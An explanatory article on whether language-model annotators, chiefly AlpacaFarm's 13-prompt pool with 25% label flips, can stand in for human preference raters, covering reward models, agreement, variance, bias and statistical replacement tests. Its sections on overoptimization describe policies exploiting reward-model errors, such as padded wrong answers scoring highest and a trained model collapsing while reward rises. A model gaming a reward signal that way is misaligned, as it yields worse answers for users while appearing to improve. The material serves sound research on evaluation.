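# Validating simulated language-model annotators as stand-ins for human preference raters

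## Why preference researchers simulate human raters

Preference learning trains language models from comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that raters pick. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear. But it needs a great many comparisons, and people are slow and expensive. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and their training set took thousands of hours of paid work.

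A company building a product may accept the cost of human raters, but a researcher comparing six training methods, each at several settings, has to pay raters again for every model evaluated. The researcher can instead use a simulated annotator, which is a language model prompted to make the comparisons in a human's place, with the aim that the experiment comes out as it would with humans. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a pool of 13 such annotators at Stanford for *AlpacaFarm*. Their crowdworkers cost about $300 per thousand comparisons, while their simulated training labels cost about $6 per thousand. They report on the project's web page that the whole simulated process takes less than a day and costs less than $200, while collecting human comparisons could take weeks.

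The saving is useful only if the simulated experiment leads to the same conclusions as the human one. Dubois and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiments with paid human raters.

### From one instruction to a win rate

One of AlpacaFarm's instructions is "What are the five most common causes of stress among people?" The process starts with the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model, a language model already trained on example instructions and answers. Suppose we sample two responses from it. One lists work, money, relationships, health and family in a single sentence, and the other explains each cause at some length. A rater picks one, and the recorded choice is a preference label. The label doesn't show how much better the chosen response was, or why.

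Optimization needs scores for responses that no rater has seen. Researchers therefore train a reward model on the labels: a copy of the SFT model, altered so that it outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to an instruction $x$. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_0)}+e^{r(x,y_1)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0))}}$$

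Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible under this formula, which depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. With a gap of 0, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance with a gap of 1 and an 88% chance with a gap of 2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win.

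The formula allows for disagreement over close pairs, but it implies that errors vanish when one response is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought people make mistakes at some constant rate even on easy comparisons. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

With a reward model in hand, there are two common ways to use it. Best-of-n leaves the SFT model as it is: the model draws n responses, and the one with the highest reward-model score becomes the answer. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model itself, over many rounds, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. It usually comes with a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximize is

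$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty is there partly because the reward model has seen only a narrow range of text, and its scores are less trustworthy outside it.

In the last step, evaluation, the finished model and a fixed reference model answer the same set of instructions, and a rater compares their answers. The win rate is the percentage of instructions on which the rater prefers the finished model's answer. AlpacaFarm uses 805 instructions, and its reference model is Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

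### When a higher score means a worse response

A reward model imperfectly approximates the rater's judgment, and optimizing against it amplifies its errors. Overoptimization is the stage at which raising the reward model's score further makes responses worse in the rater's judgment.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a rater would grade ordinary responses anywhere from 0 to 10, evenly spread, and the reward model scores all of these correctly. But one response in 200 is long, padded and wrong. The rater would give it a 3, and the reward model, which has learned to like length, gives it an 11. On average, best-of-n then produces this:

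| Responses drawn | Reward-model score of the answer | Rater's grade for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 3.0 |

The reward model is the same in every row and is wrong about only 0.5% of responses. A padded response rarely appears in four draws, so picking the top score works well. At least one is almost certain to appear in a thousand draws, and it always gets the top score.

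Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with real people. They optimized summarization models to different degrees against one reward model and had their labelers compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Researchers therefore need to know when to stop optimizing, and a simulated experiment that misses the turning point is a poor guide to that decision.

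### Three jobs for a model rater

Language models now stand in for human raters in three kinds of work, which make different demands.

A developer may want simulated raters to produce training labels for a product. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for example, replaces some of the human feedback used to train an assistant with feedback from a model. For this purpose, a rater with better judgment than the average crowdworker is an improvement.

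Model raters also judge finished models, and consistency is useful there too. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five recent language models re-judge 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous systems. Among 23 pairs of systems with a clear human winner, two of the judges identified that winner in 22 pairs from only 25 verdicts per pair, while eight pairs required 50 or more human votes.

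Dubois and colleagues state that they want to use simulated labels to learn which algorithms and settings work, and then apply that knowledge with human labels, rather than to train a good model on the simulated labels. A simulated annotator must therefore copy human faults as well as human judgment. If human raters' inconsistency damages the reward model, the simulated labels have to do similar damage. Dubois and colleagues therefore deliberately reversed some of their simulated labels, a step that Constitutional AI does not have.

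A model that "can replace" human raters for labeling or judging may still be a poor simulator of them. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical test for replacement. It swaps one human label per item for the model's label and checks that agreement within the panel does not drop by more than a small margin. With the best prompt for each model, 95 of 201 pairings of model and dataset passed. A model that raises the panel's agreement passes easily, which is sensible for product labels and judging. In a simulator, higher agreement could be a defect, because it makes the experiment less noisy than one with human raters. Omar and colleagues state that their main test covers uses that need only the signal raters share, and they offer variants for studies of disagreement.

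### Earlier simulators

Researchers simulated feedback well before language models could read instructions and compare answers. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on video games and simulated robots, once with human labels and once with a synthetic rater that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On most of the games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. On one robot task human labels did better, apparently because the raters were told to favor robots that stood upright. Results from an error-free simulator therefore usually overstated how well human labels would work, by an amount that varied from task to task.

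In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) deliberately added errors to simulated ratings. They rated each translation with BLEU, an automatic score of its overlap with a reference translation, and made the ratings coarser, noisier, or skewed toward harshness or generosity. They fitted the amount of noise to real people's ratings of 7,200 sentences, and at that level the gains from training shrank by about 30%. Noise did more harm than coarseness or skew.

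Four years later, in *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) introduced several kinds of flawed teachers for simulated robots. Some choose at random when the options are close, some attend mostly to the end of a clip, some skip questions or declare ties, and some give the wrong answer 10% of the time. The two algorithms they tested coped fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly when some were wrong. Unlike Nguyen and colleagues, they did not fit these flaws to human data, and they acknowledge that a teacher with only one of them may not resemble a real person.

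Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) simulated human raters for a different reason in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracing overoptimization in detail takes so many labels that collecting them from humans would be too expensive. Instead, a large, fixed reward model, called a gold reward model, labeled pairs of responses in place of humans, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. Because the gold model's score counted as the true preference, the experimenters could measure the true quality of a response at any point. The labels contained no noise, since the response with the higher gold score always won.

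In all of these simulators, the ground truth is a number the experimenter can look up. A language model prompted to choose between two answers has no such number, so researchers can only check it by comparing its choices with people's.

### Four levels of testing

That check can take place at four levels.

| Level | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|
| Single labels | The simulated and the human choice on the same pair of responses |
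| Ranking of methods | The order of training methods in the simulated and in the human experiment |
| Optimization curve | Whether, and where, win rates turn down as the reward-model score rises |
| Trained model | How humans rate a model trained on simulated labels |

Single labels are the easiest to test and are tested most often. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) wrote in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there was still no standard procedure for deciding when a model may replace human annotators. They proposed one, and AltRA-Test extends it.

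Good agreement on single labels does not guarantee the right ranking of methods, because a win rate is an average and the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Suppose two methods have human win rates of 60% and 55%. A rater that is wrong at random on 30% of instructions will give win rates of 54% and 52%, which keeps the right order. A rater that is wrong on only 10% of instructions, but always in favor of the second method, will put that method ahead, 65% to 60%.

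In Han and Kim's study, a judge could agree poorly with individual human votes and still rank systems much as humans did. Agreement with individual votes was low for all five judges, with Cohen's kappa (0 at chance level, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from 0.05 to 0.30. Some of the disagreement was noise in the votes, since each contest had a single voter. The match between the judges' rankings of nine systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 on Kendall's tau, where 1 is an identical order. Judges with higher kappa also ranked better, but few people would expect a nearly correct ranking from a judge with a kappa of 0.27.

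Rank correlation can also overstate how good a simulator is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, points out that a high rank correlation is easier to reach when there are many systems of very different quality. A judge can then score well even if it can't tell the best few systems apart.

The optimization curve is harder to get right because the responses change during training. A ranking test usually looks at each method at one chosen setting, while the curve depends on how raters and the reward model behave on text that the SFT model would rarely have written. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, the level expected by chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback. *What Makes a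 Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the more general point that accuracy on a benchmark's fixed pairs can be misleading, because training applies the reward model to the current model's own outputs.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained the same smaller model with rewards from each of two language models that pick the better response about equally often (74.1% and 74.7% on one benchmark, 87.9% and 88.5% on another). The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the trained model kept improving on outside tests with one rater and collapsed with the other. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), the reward model with the lowest benchmark score among eight strong ones, 55.5, led to the best PPO result, though all eight results were close. These experiments test models that supply rewards, a step after labeling, but a simulated annotator's agreement rate may also fail to predict how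 well training will go.

Even a simulator that reproduces the human overoptimization curve may train models that people dislike. The win rates in a simulated curve come from simulated raters, and people may not share their preferences. Labels noisy enough to reproduce human overoptimization are also poor training data. Dubois and colleagues found that people preferred the model trained on labels from one consistent GPT-4 prompt to the model trained on noisier labels that imitated human raters better. That result is a reason not to use the noisy simulator to label data for a product, but a researcher choosing between algorithms may still use it if its ranking of algorithms and its curve match those from human raters.

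## How AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators are built

The experiment needs a model to write the responses that annotators compare. Dubois and colleagues started with the 52,000 instructions and example responses used to train Alpaca, an earlier Stanford model. They used 42,000 of them and kept the rest for later work.

| Instructions | Use |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Fine-tuning the base model on the example responses |
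| 10,000 | Collecting preference labels |
| 20,000 | Unlabeled instructions for PPO and similar methods to train on |
| 2,000 | Development and tuning |

The base model is LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. Fine-tuning it on the first 10,000 examples gives the SFT model, which then writes pairs of responses to the second 10,000 instructions. The simulated and human experiments are the same up to this point. Simulated annotators then label the pairs in the first, and people label them in the second.

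The 805 evaluation instructions come from five public test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. Dubois and colleagues wanted the mix to resemble what people had typed into a public demo of Alpaca. They could not release the demo inputs themselves for privacy reasons. The evaluation instructions are fairly simple, such as "What if Turing had not cracked the Enigma code during World War II?", and have no follow-up turns.

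### Thirteen raters from three models

Dubois and colleagues first tried the simplest simulated annotator, a single GPT-4 prompt. It agreed with people about as often as people agree with each other, but it was much too consistent. Crowdworkers' answers vary because different people like different things and because one person may answer the same question differently on another day. AlpacaFarm imitates the first kind of variation with a pool of simulated annotators and the second mostly with random label flips.

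Five of the 13 annotators in the pool run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. Each prompt gives guidance on what makes a good response. The prompts differ in how many worked examples they include, whether the model must answer in plain text or in JSON (a structured data format), and how many pairs it judges at once. Some of these differences began as a way to save money. Because worked examples make a prompt long and expensive, the GPT-4 annotators judge up to five pairs in one prompt so that each batch needs only one copy of the examples.

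Only two of the 13 annotators were designed to differ in taste. Both run on GPT-4, with one prompted to prefer long responses and the other short ones. Most of the other differences, such as JSON versus plain text, have no obvious counterpart among people. Dubois and colleagues say the annotators were "developed at different stages of the project", so nobody modeled them on 13 particular kinds of rater. When they measured how often the annotators agreed with one another, the results clustered by underlying model, which makes the pool closer to three families of raters than to 13 independent individuals. Switching from GPT-4 to ChatGPT changed the labels more than rewording a GPT-4 prompt did.

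ChatGPT was the hardest to use. It often didn't choose a response and gave answers such as "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences". Dubois and colleagues made words like "Neither" and "Both" less likely in its output. They also found that asking for a short explanation, followed by a true-or-false field saying whether the first response was better, helped. Their crowdworkers couldn't declare a tie either, though they could mark a response as only slightly better.

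Two settings make a single annotator's labels inconsistent. All 13 annotators sample at temperature 1.0, so the model draws its words at random according to their probabilities, and a second run on the same prompt can produce the opposite label. The code also shuffles which response appears first, because the models tended to favor the first one. Shuffling keeps this bias from helping either response on average but doesn't remove it. If an annotator would pick the first response regardless of content, shuffling makes its label random.

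### Flipping a quarter of the labels

Dubois and colleagues add a 25% flip rate to the training labels. Their code replaces a random half of the labels with fair coin tosses, rather than reversing labels directly. Each toss has a 50% chance of matching the label it replaces, so on average a quarter of all labels are flipped.

The two procedures are exactly equivalent. Let $q$ be the probability that the pool prefers response A to response B. Under direct flipping, A gets the label if the pool chose A and no flip occurred, or if the pool chose B and a flip did:

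$$0.75\,q+0.25\,(1-q)=0.25+0.5\,q$$

With the coin, A gets the label through the pool half the time and through the toss the other half:

$$0.5\,q+0.5\times 0.5=0.25+0.5\,q$$

The coin version is cheaper because a coin toss doesn't require a language model. Labeling 10,000 pairs takes about 5,000 model judgments, so training labels cost $6 per thousand, compared with $12 for unflipped labels from the same pool. Noisier labels would cost even less, because a 35% flip rate would require model judgments for only 30% of the pairs.

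If the pool prefers A more than half the time, A still gets more than half the labels after the flips, and in this sense the noise is unbiased. But the flips move every preference rate halfway toward 50%, so even a response that the whole pool prefers gets the label only 75% of the time.

Win rates shrink in the same way. Methods keep their order, but halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of instructions needed to detect a difference. Dubois and colleagues therefore evaluate with the pool alone.

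AlpacaFarm uses a 25% flip rate because it was the smallest rate tried that produced overoptimization. It isn't an estimate of how often a person contradicts an earlier answer. In their earlier translation experiments, Nguyen and colleagues instead fitted the noise to real people's ratings.

### Three sources of labels and their prices

AlpacaFarm's experiments use the pool with flips, the pool without flips, and one GPT-4 prompt from the pool on its own.

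| Source | Prompts | Temperature | Label flip rate | Price per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training annotator | All 13 | 1.0 | 25% | $6 |
| Evaluation annotator | All 13 | 1.0 | 0% | $12 |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | One | 0 | 0% | $15.30 |
| Crowdworkers | | | | $300 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the price of the single GPT-4 annotator in *AlpacaEval*, an evaluation tool by the same group. This annotator costs more than the pool because eight of the pool's 13 annotators run on cheaper models.

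The single GPT-4 annotator serves as a comparison, since the annotator pool and label flips would be unnecessary if one good prompt gave the same experimental results. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next word, so an identical prompt should give an identical label. The label for a pair may still change if the two responses swap places or if the other pairs in the prompt are different. The documentation of *AlpacaEval* lists both among the sources of randomness in automatic annotators.

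That tool serves a different purpose, and its default annotators leave out the variation that AlpacaFarm adds. Its developers recommend choosing an evaluator with low variance so that results are reproducible, and offer the 13-annotator pool and the 25% flips as options for simulating people.

Simulated annotators produce 10,000 training labels for $60, compared with $3,000 for crowdworkers. Evaluating one model on 805 instructions costs about $10 with simulated annotators and $242 with crowdworkers. The simulated training labels cost less than the computing, which Dubois and colleagues put at about $63 for training the SFT model and the reward model, and the same again for their best PPO run.

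### One pair through the pool

Take the short and the long response to the question about common causes of stress. To get a training label, the simulator goes through these steps:

1. It decides at random whether this pair gets a coin toss. If so, the toss is the label and no model reads the responses.
2. Otherwise it picks one of the 13 annotators at random. Suppose it picks a ChatGPT annotator that answers in JSON.
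3. It puts the two responses in random order and inserts them into that annotator's prompt. Each annotator has one prompt for instructions that come with extra input text and one for those that don't, and this question needs the second.
4. ChatGPT writes a short explanation and marks whether the first response is better.
5. The simulator undoes the shuffling and records which response won.

Suppose ten of the 13 annotators would always choose the long response and the other three would always choose the short one. The evaluation annotator would then choose the long response 77% of the time, and the training annotator 63% of the time. The single GPT-4 annotator would choose the same response every time.

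The reward model receives only one label for the pair, without these percentages or a record of which annotator chose it. A label favoring the shorter response may come from an annotator that prefers brevity, an unlucky sample or a random coin flip. One label isn't enough to distinguish differences between raters from the inconsistency of one rater.

Over thousands of pairs, the annotator pool and random label flipping produce different patterns of disagreement. Annotators in the pool are likely to disagree about length but agree that a response which ignores the question is bad, so their disagreement is concentrated in certain kinds of pair. Random flipping reverses the label on an obvious pair as often as on a close one.

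The random choices are also repeatable. *AlpacaEval* reuses AlpacaFarm's randomization code and derives every random choice, including the response order and the annotator, from the instruction. When a researcher evaluates two models, the same annotator judges both models' responses to a given instruction, which makes the comparison fairer.

### Other ways to build a noisy rater

A simulated annotator can also be built from a trained reward model instead of a prompted pool. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) did this in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, where they studied how to choose which pairs to show raters so that fewer labels are needed. Their rater had to label tens of thousands of pairs, whichever ones the learning algorithm produced. They trained a large reward model, built on Google's Gemini Pro, on Anthropic's human preference data, where it predicted the human choice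 about 75% of the time. This "oracle" scores both responses, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a probability, and the simulator draws the label at random with that probability. For evaluation they average the probabilities instead of drawing labels, for much the same reason that AlpacaFarm leaves out the flips.

This design is a noisy version of the gold reward model that Gao and colleagues used, in which the higher score always won. Two draws for the same pair gave the same label about 62% of the time on average. An otherwise perfectly consistent annotator with 25% of its labels flipped at random would agree with itself about as often, since $0.75^2+0.25^2=0.625$. But the flips alone give 62.5% agreement on every pair, whereas the oracle's agreement varied between pairs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Because its labels follow Bradley-Terry, the oracle can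 simulate hesitation over close pairs, which a fixed flip rate cannot, but it can't simulate careless mistakes on easy ones.

Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute the noise to differences between raters, because they think a rater who saw the same pair several times would be unlikely to give inconsistent answers. Dubois and colleagues attribute a similar amount of noise to inconsistency within a single rater. Both explanations fit data with one label per pair, and telling them apart would require repeated labels from the same people.

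Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, made the amount of noise adjustable to learn which raters would benefit from the interface they were designing, which splits long responses into separate claims for human raters to compare. A language model scores each text for helpfulness from 0 to 1. The simulated rater then chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with every score multiplied by a number $\beta$ that Shi and colleagues call rationality. If two texts score 0.8 and 0.6, the rater chooses at random at $\beta=0$, picks the higher-scoring text 60% of the time at $\beta=2$, and picks it 88% of the time at $\beta=10$. They tried values from 0 to 10 but did not fit any of them to human choices.

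In simulation, splitting the text helped at every setting below $\beta=2$. Shi and colleagues then tested the interface on 160 people, and accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%. The gain was 6.4 points among participants who were less than fully certain. This agrees only loosely with the simulation, because 138 of the 160 participants were in that group. The researchers add that real readers concentrate on some comparisons and skip others, which the simulated raters could not do.

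Varying a parameter like $\beta$ is useful for testing how well a method works as raters get worse, and AlpacaFarm's flip rate can serve the same purpose. Neither $\beta$ nor the oracle can represent raters with conflicting tastes, because each response has a single score. For example, if three raters rank responses A, B and C as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can produce that cycle, but a pool of different annotators can. The reward models in all these experiments also give each response one score. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' setup, the simulated rater therefore follows the same formula that the learner assumes, so their experiment can't show what happens when people depart from it.

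## Comparing individual simulated labels with human labels

The simplest check on a simulator is to show it and several people the same pair of responses and see whether they choose the same one. According to *AlpacaEval*, four crowdworkers labeled each of about 650 pairs from AlpacaFarm's evaluation set, where each pair compared a model's response with Davinci003's. To score a crowdworker, the researchers check whether one of the four labels matches the majority of the other three. To score the simulator, they check whether its label matches the majority of three human labels.

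Dubois and colleagues report that a held-out crowdworker matched the majority 66% of the time, the evaluation annotator 65%, and the best single GPT-4 prompt 68%. With 650 pairs, the sampling error on each figure is close to two percentage points, so this test can't distinguish the three.

The training annotator has to score lower. If half of its labels are chosen at random and the other half match the majority 65% of the time, it will match on about 57.5% of pairs. Dubois and colleagues argue that unbiased noise of this kind doesn't make the annotator less faithful.

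Agreement may also be lower on the training pairs, because both responses in a pair come from the SFT model and some differ only in punctuation. In about 18% of their choices, the crowdworkers marked the response they chose as only slightly better, and the experiments treated those choices like any other label.

### Annotator variance and annotator bias

A rater can agree with the majority fairly often and still be far more consistent than people. Dubois and colleagues therefore use two more measures, which they define somewhat differently from the usual statistical definitions.

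Annotator variance is calculated from four labels per pair, all from the same source. Each label is compared with the majority of the other three, and the variance is the share of labels that differ, averaged over all pairs.

Suppose four crowdworkers compare the short and long answers about stress, and three choose the long one. Each label is compared with the majority of the other three. The "short" label disagrees with that majority and each "long" label agrees, so the pair contributes 1/4. Four identical labels contribute 0. An even split contributes 1, because the other three labels always favor the opposite response two to one. If the workers chose between the responses at random with equal probability, the average would be 0.5.

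| Source | Annotator variance |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 annotator | 0.10 |
| Evaluation annotator | 0.26 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 |
| Training annotator | 0.43 |

For the crowdworkers, this is the agreement figure again, since they match the majority about 66% of the time. Their variance is almost midway between those of the evaluation and training annotators.

A simple model reproduces both of the pool's figures. Suppose a source favors one response with probability $q$ on every pair. The majority of three labels then favors that response with probability $m$, and the variance $v$ follows:

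$$m=3q^2-2q^3,\qquad v=q(1-m)+(1-q)m$$

With $q=0.8$, the variance is 0.26, which matches the measured value for the pool without flips. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers $q$ to 0.65 and raises the variance to 0.43, which matches the measured value for the training annotator. In this model, a flip rate of about 11% would match the crowdworkers. Applying the 25% flips to the single GPT-4 prompt would give about 0.38, also closer to the crowdworkers than the training annotator is. The 25% rate produces more variance than the crowdworkers show because it was chosen to produce overoptimization. Whether human-level variance causes overoptimization in people's labels is a separate question.

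Annotator bias is the average rate at which the majority of four simulated labels disagrees with the majority of four human labels for the same pair, with ties broken at random. For example, if three of the four simulated labels favor the short answer about stress and three of the four crowdworkers favor the long one, the pair counts as 1. A pair counts as 0 if the majorities agree, and the bias is the average over all pairs.

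Dubois and colleagues report a bias of 0.38 for the evaluation annotator, 0.35 for the training annotator and 0.33 for one of their best GPT-4 prompts. It is surprising that the training annotator has a lower bias than the evaluation annotator, because flips make a majority of four labels less reliable and should push its bias up. The difference could be due to chance, or the two figures may be swapped in the paper.

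The crowdworkers' own bias is 0 only because the calculation compares their majority with itself. A second panel of four people from the same crowd would not score 0. If, on each pair, 74% of the crowd would choose the same response, which gives roughly the observed human variance, two separate panels of four would have different majorities on 28% of pairs. If the crowd were unanimous on a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the panels would differ on about 34%. A bias of 0.33 or 0.38 is therefore much closer to human performance than it looks. *AlpacaEval*'s documentation also warns that an estimate from so few labels probably overstates the true bias.

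### Tastes that people and the simulator share

Two raters can have the same agreement rate and very different tastes, so Dubois and colleagues also compared stylistic preferences. People chose the longer response 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators 64%. When only one response contained a list, people chose that response 69% of the time and the simulated annotators 63%. They conclude that training in the simulator and training on human labels optimize similar preferences.

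These matching totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the simulator and the crowd may favor length on different pairs. Two raters who choose the longer response 62% and 64% of the time, but whose choices are otherwise independent, would agree on only 53% of pairs. The gap on lists is also large enough to matter in training, since a model trained on simulated labels would be rewarded less for using lists than one trained on human labels.

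Two biases appeared only in the simulator, one toward whichever response comes first and one toward text written by the model that the annotator runs on. Shuffling the order offsets the first. To counter the second, Dubois and colleagues used the same training data for every method they compared. That control works for their own models, but not for the outside systems in the same evaluation, which included GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Davinci003 wrote the reference answers, and every annotator runs on one of these three models.

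### How well length alone predicts human labels

*AlpacaEval*'s developers scored many automatic raters on the same human labels, including a rule that always picks the longer response.

| Rater | Agreement with human majority | Annotator bias | Annotator variance | Chooses the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with *AlpacaEval*'s prompt | 69.2% | 0.28 | 0.15 | 68% |
| AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 annotator | 66.4% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 60% |
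| Crowdworker | 65.7% | 0 | 0.34 | 64% |
| Davinci003 | 64.1% | 0.34 | 0.23 | 70% |
| Always the longer response | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0 | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 0.39 | 0.34 | 59% |

The length rule uses only the length of the responses, yet it agrees with the human majority 62.2% of the time. That is about 12 points above the 50% expected by chance, compared with 15 points for the evaluation annotator. Both have a bias of 0.38.

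The evaluation annotator picks the shorter response about a third of the time, so it doesn't measure only length. But agreement rates fall in a narrow range, and the highest achievable rate depends on how people's preferences are distributed. In the first of the two imaginary crowds, 74% of people favor the same response on every pair, and a rater who always knew the more popular response would match a three-person majority 83% of the time. In the second, people are unanimous on a third of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the same perfect rater would match only about 66% of the time. An agreement rate of 65% could therefore be nearly perfect or quite poor, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. The length rule does much worse than the model raters at ranking whole systems, though that comparison covers only nine systems.

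ChatGPT has almost the same variance as the crowdworkers but agrees with them less than any other rater in the table does. A simulator needs to be inconsistent on the pairs where people are inconsistent, and average variance doesn't measure that.

AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 annotator has a variance of 0.19 here, compared with 0.10 in the original paper. The difference may come from how much of the prompt the researchers shuffled between repeats.

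*AlpacaEval*'s developers recommend an evaluator with variance below about 0.2 that picks the longer response less than about 70% of the time. They suspect that the crowdworkers' preference for longer responses is a fault in the crowdworkers. By the variance threshold, both AlpacaFarm's evaluation annotator and people are too inconsistent to be good evaluators. A simulator needs that inconsistency. It also needs the preference for length, because without it the simulated labels would train a different reward model from the one human labels produce.

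### Who the human raters were

AlpacaFarm collected its human labels from a small, carefully filtered group of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Five of the paper's student authors first labeled a shared set of pairs. AlpacaFarm then tested 34 workers on 25 pairs where most of the students agreed, and kept the 16 whose labels best matched the students', all with agreement above 70%.

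During the main labeling, Dubois and colleagues also compared each worker's choices with GPT-4's. They stopped working with one person who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, far less than the others, and deleted that person's labels. In their limitations section, they report 13 crowdworkers, although these steps leave 15.

Both filters could raise the agreement figures. Workers who share the authors' judgment will tend to agree with one another, which raises the 66% and lowers the human variance of 0.35. The authors also wrote the simulated annotators' prompts, so choosing workers who think like them may increase agreement between the simulator and the crowd.

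The GPT-4 check is more worrying in principle, because it used the simulator's main model to decide whose labels to include in the human data, though its effect was probably small. If the worker had supplied a sixteenth of the labels and the others agreed with GPT-4 66% of the time, keeping the worker's labels would have lowered average agreement by one percentage point. Excluding the worker may also have been right, since someone clicking at random would agree with GPT-4 half the time, but a careful person with unusual tastes might too. Showing the worker some pairs twice would have helped distinguish between these explanations, because a careful person would mostly repeat the same choices.

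Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their crowdworkers may not reflect broader human preferences. A wider group would probably disagree more, so 0.35 is the target only for simulating this crowd.

### Statistical tests for replacing a human rater

Dubois and colleagues compare 65% with 66% informally. Researchers have since proposed three formal tests of whether a model can replace a human rater.

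Calderon and colleagues published theirs, the alternative annotator test, in 2025. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher computes the share of the remaining people who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person set aside.
3. The model gets a point on an item if its share is at least as high as the person's. The person gets a point on the same terms, so a tie gives a point to both.
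4. A t-test checks whether the model's rate of points is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is: 0.1 against crowdworkers, 0.15 against skilled annotators and 0.2 against experts.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

For example, a model that gets points on 80% of items can beat a crowdworker who gets them on 85%, if there are enough items to rule out chance.

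In MT-Bench, one of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, experts compared pairs of conversations with language models. The experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, and GPT-4o, the best of six models, matched their majority 68% of the time. These figures look similar to AlpacaFarm's, yet in the main experiment none of the six models beat even one expert. The reason may lie more in the data than in the models, because MT-Bench has about two experts per item, and setting one aside usually leaves only one opinion to compare with.

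The test also rewards consistency. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal rater under their scoring always returns the majority label. Such a rater would have an annotator variance of 0, which AlpacaFarm is designed to avoid.

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which crowdsourced preference data rarely offers. Omar and colleagues later developed the AltRA-Test, which removes this requirement by ignoring who gave each label. It draws items at random, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each. It then copies this human panel and replaces one label per item with the model's to make a mixed panel. It measures agreement in both panels with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The test runs this procedure 300 times, and the model passes if agreement in the mixed panel is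 above the lowest acceptable level in at least about 95% of the runs.

That level depends on how much people disagree. Replacing a human may increase disagreement by up to 10%. In MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between responses, human agreement is 0.28, so disagreement is 0.72 and agreement may fall by 0.072, to about 0.21. Replacing a human with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

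Omar and colleagues checked their test on an image dataset with known correct answers. In 44 of 45 cases, the test correctly showed whether the model was at least as accurate as the average person. They advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because a model answering at random can pass when agreement is very low. The two imaginary crowds above would have an alpha of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so AlpacaFarm's data would probably only just qualify.

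With the default prompt, 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset passed. In 49 of those 71, the model raised the panel's agreement, which could be a defect in a simulator. Omar and colleagues offer one variant, an equivalence version, in which a model fails if it changes agreement by more than the margin in either direction. This version suits a simulator better but needs far more data. They have tried it only on synthetic data, where raters exactly as noisy as the humans passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

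He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, had earlier proposed an equivalence test. They replace each person in a group with the model, one at a time, and measure the average change in Krippendorff's alpha. The largest acceptable change is a fraction, such as 0.5, of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people labeling the same items. Two one-sided t-tests then check whether the change is within this limit in both directions.

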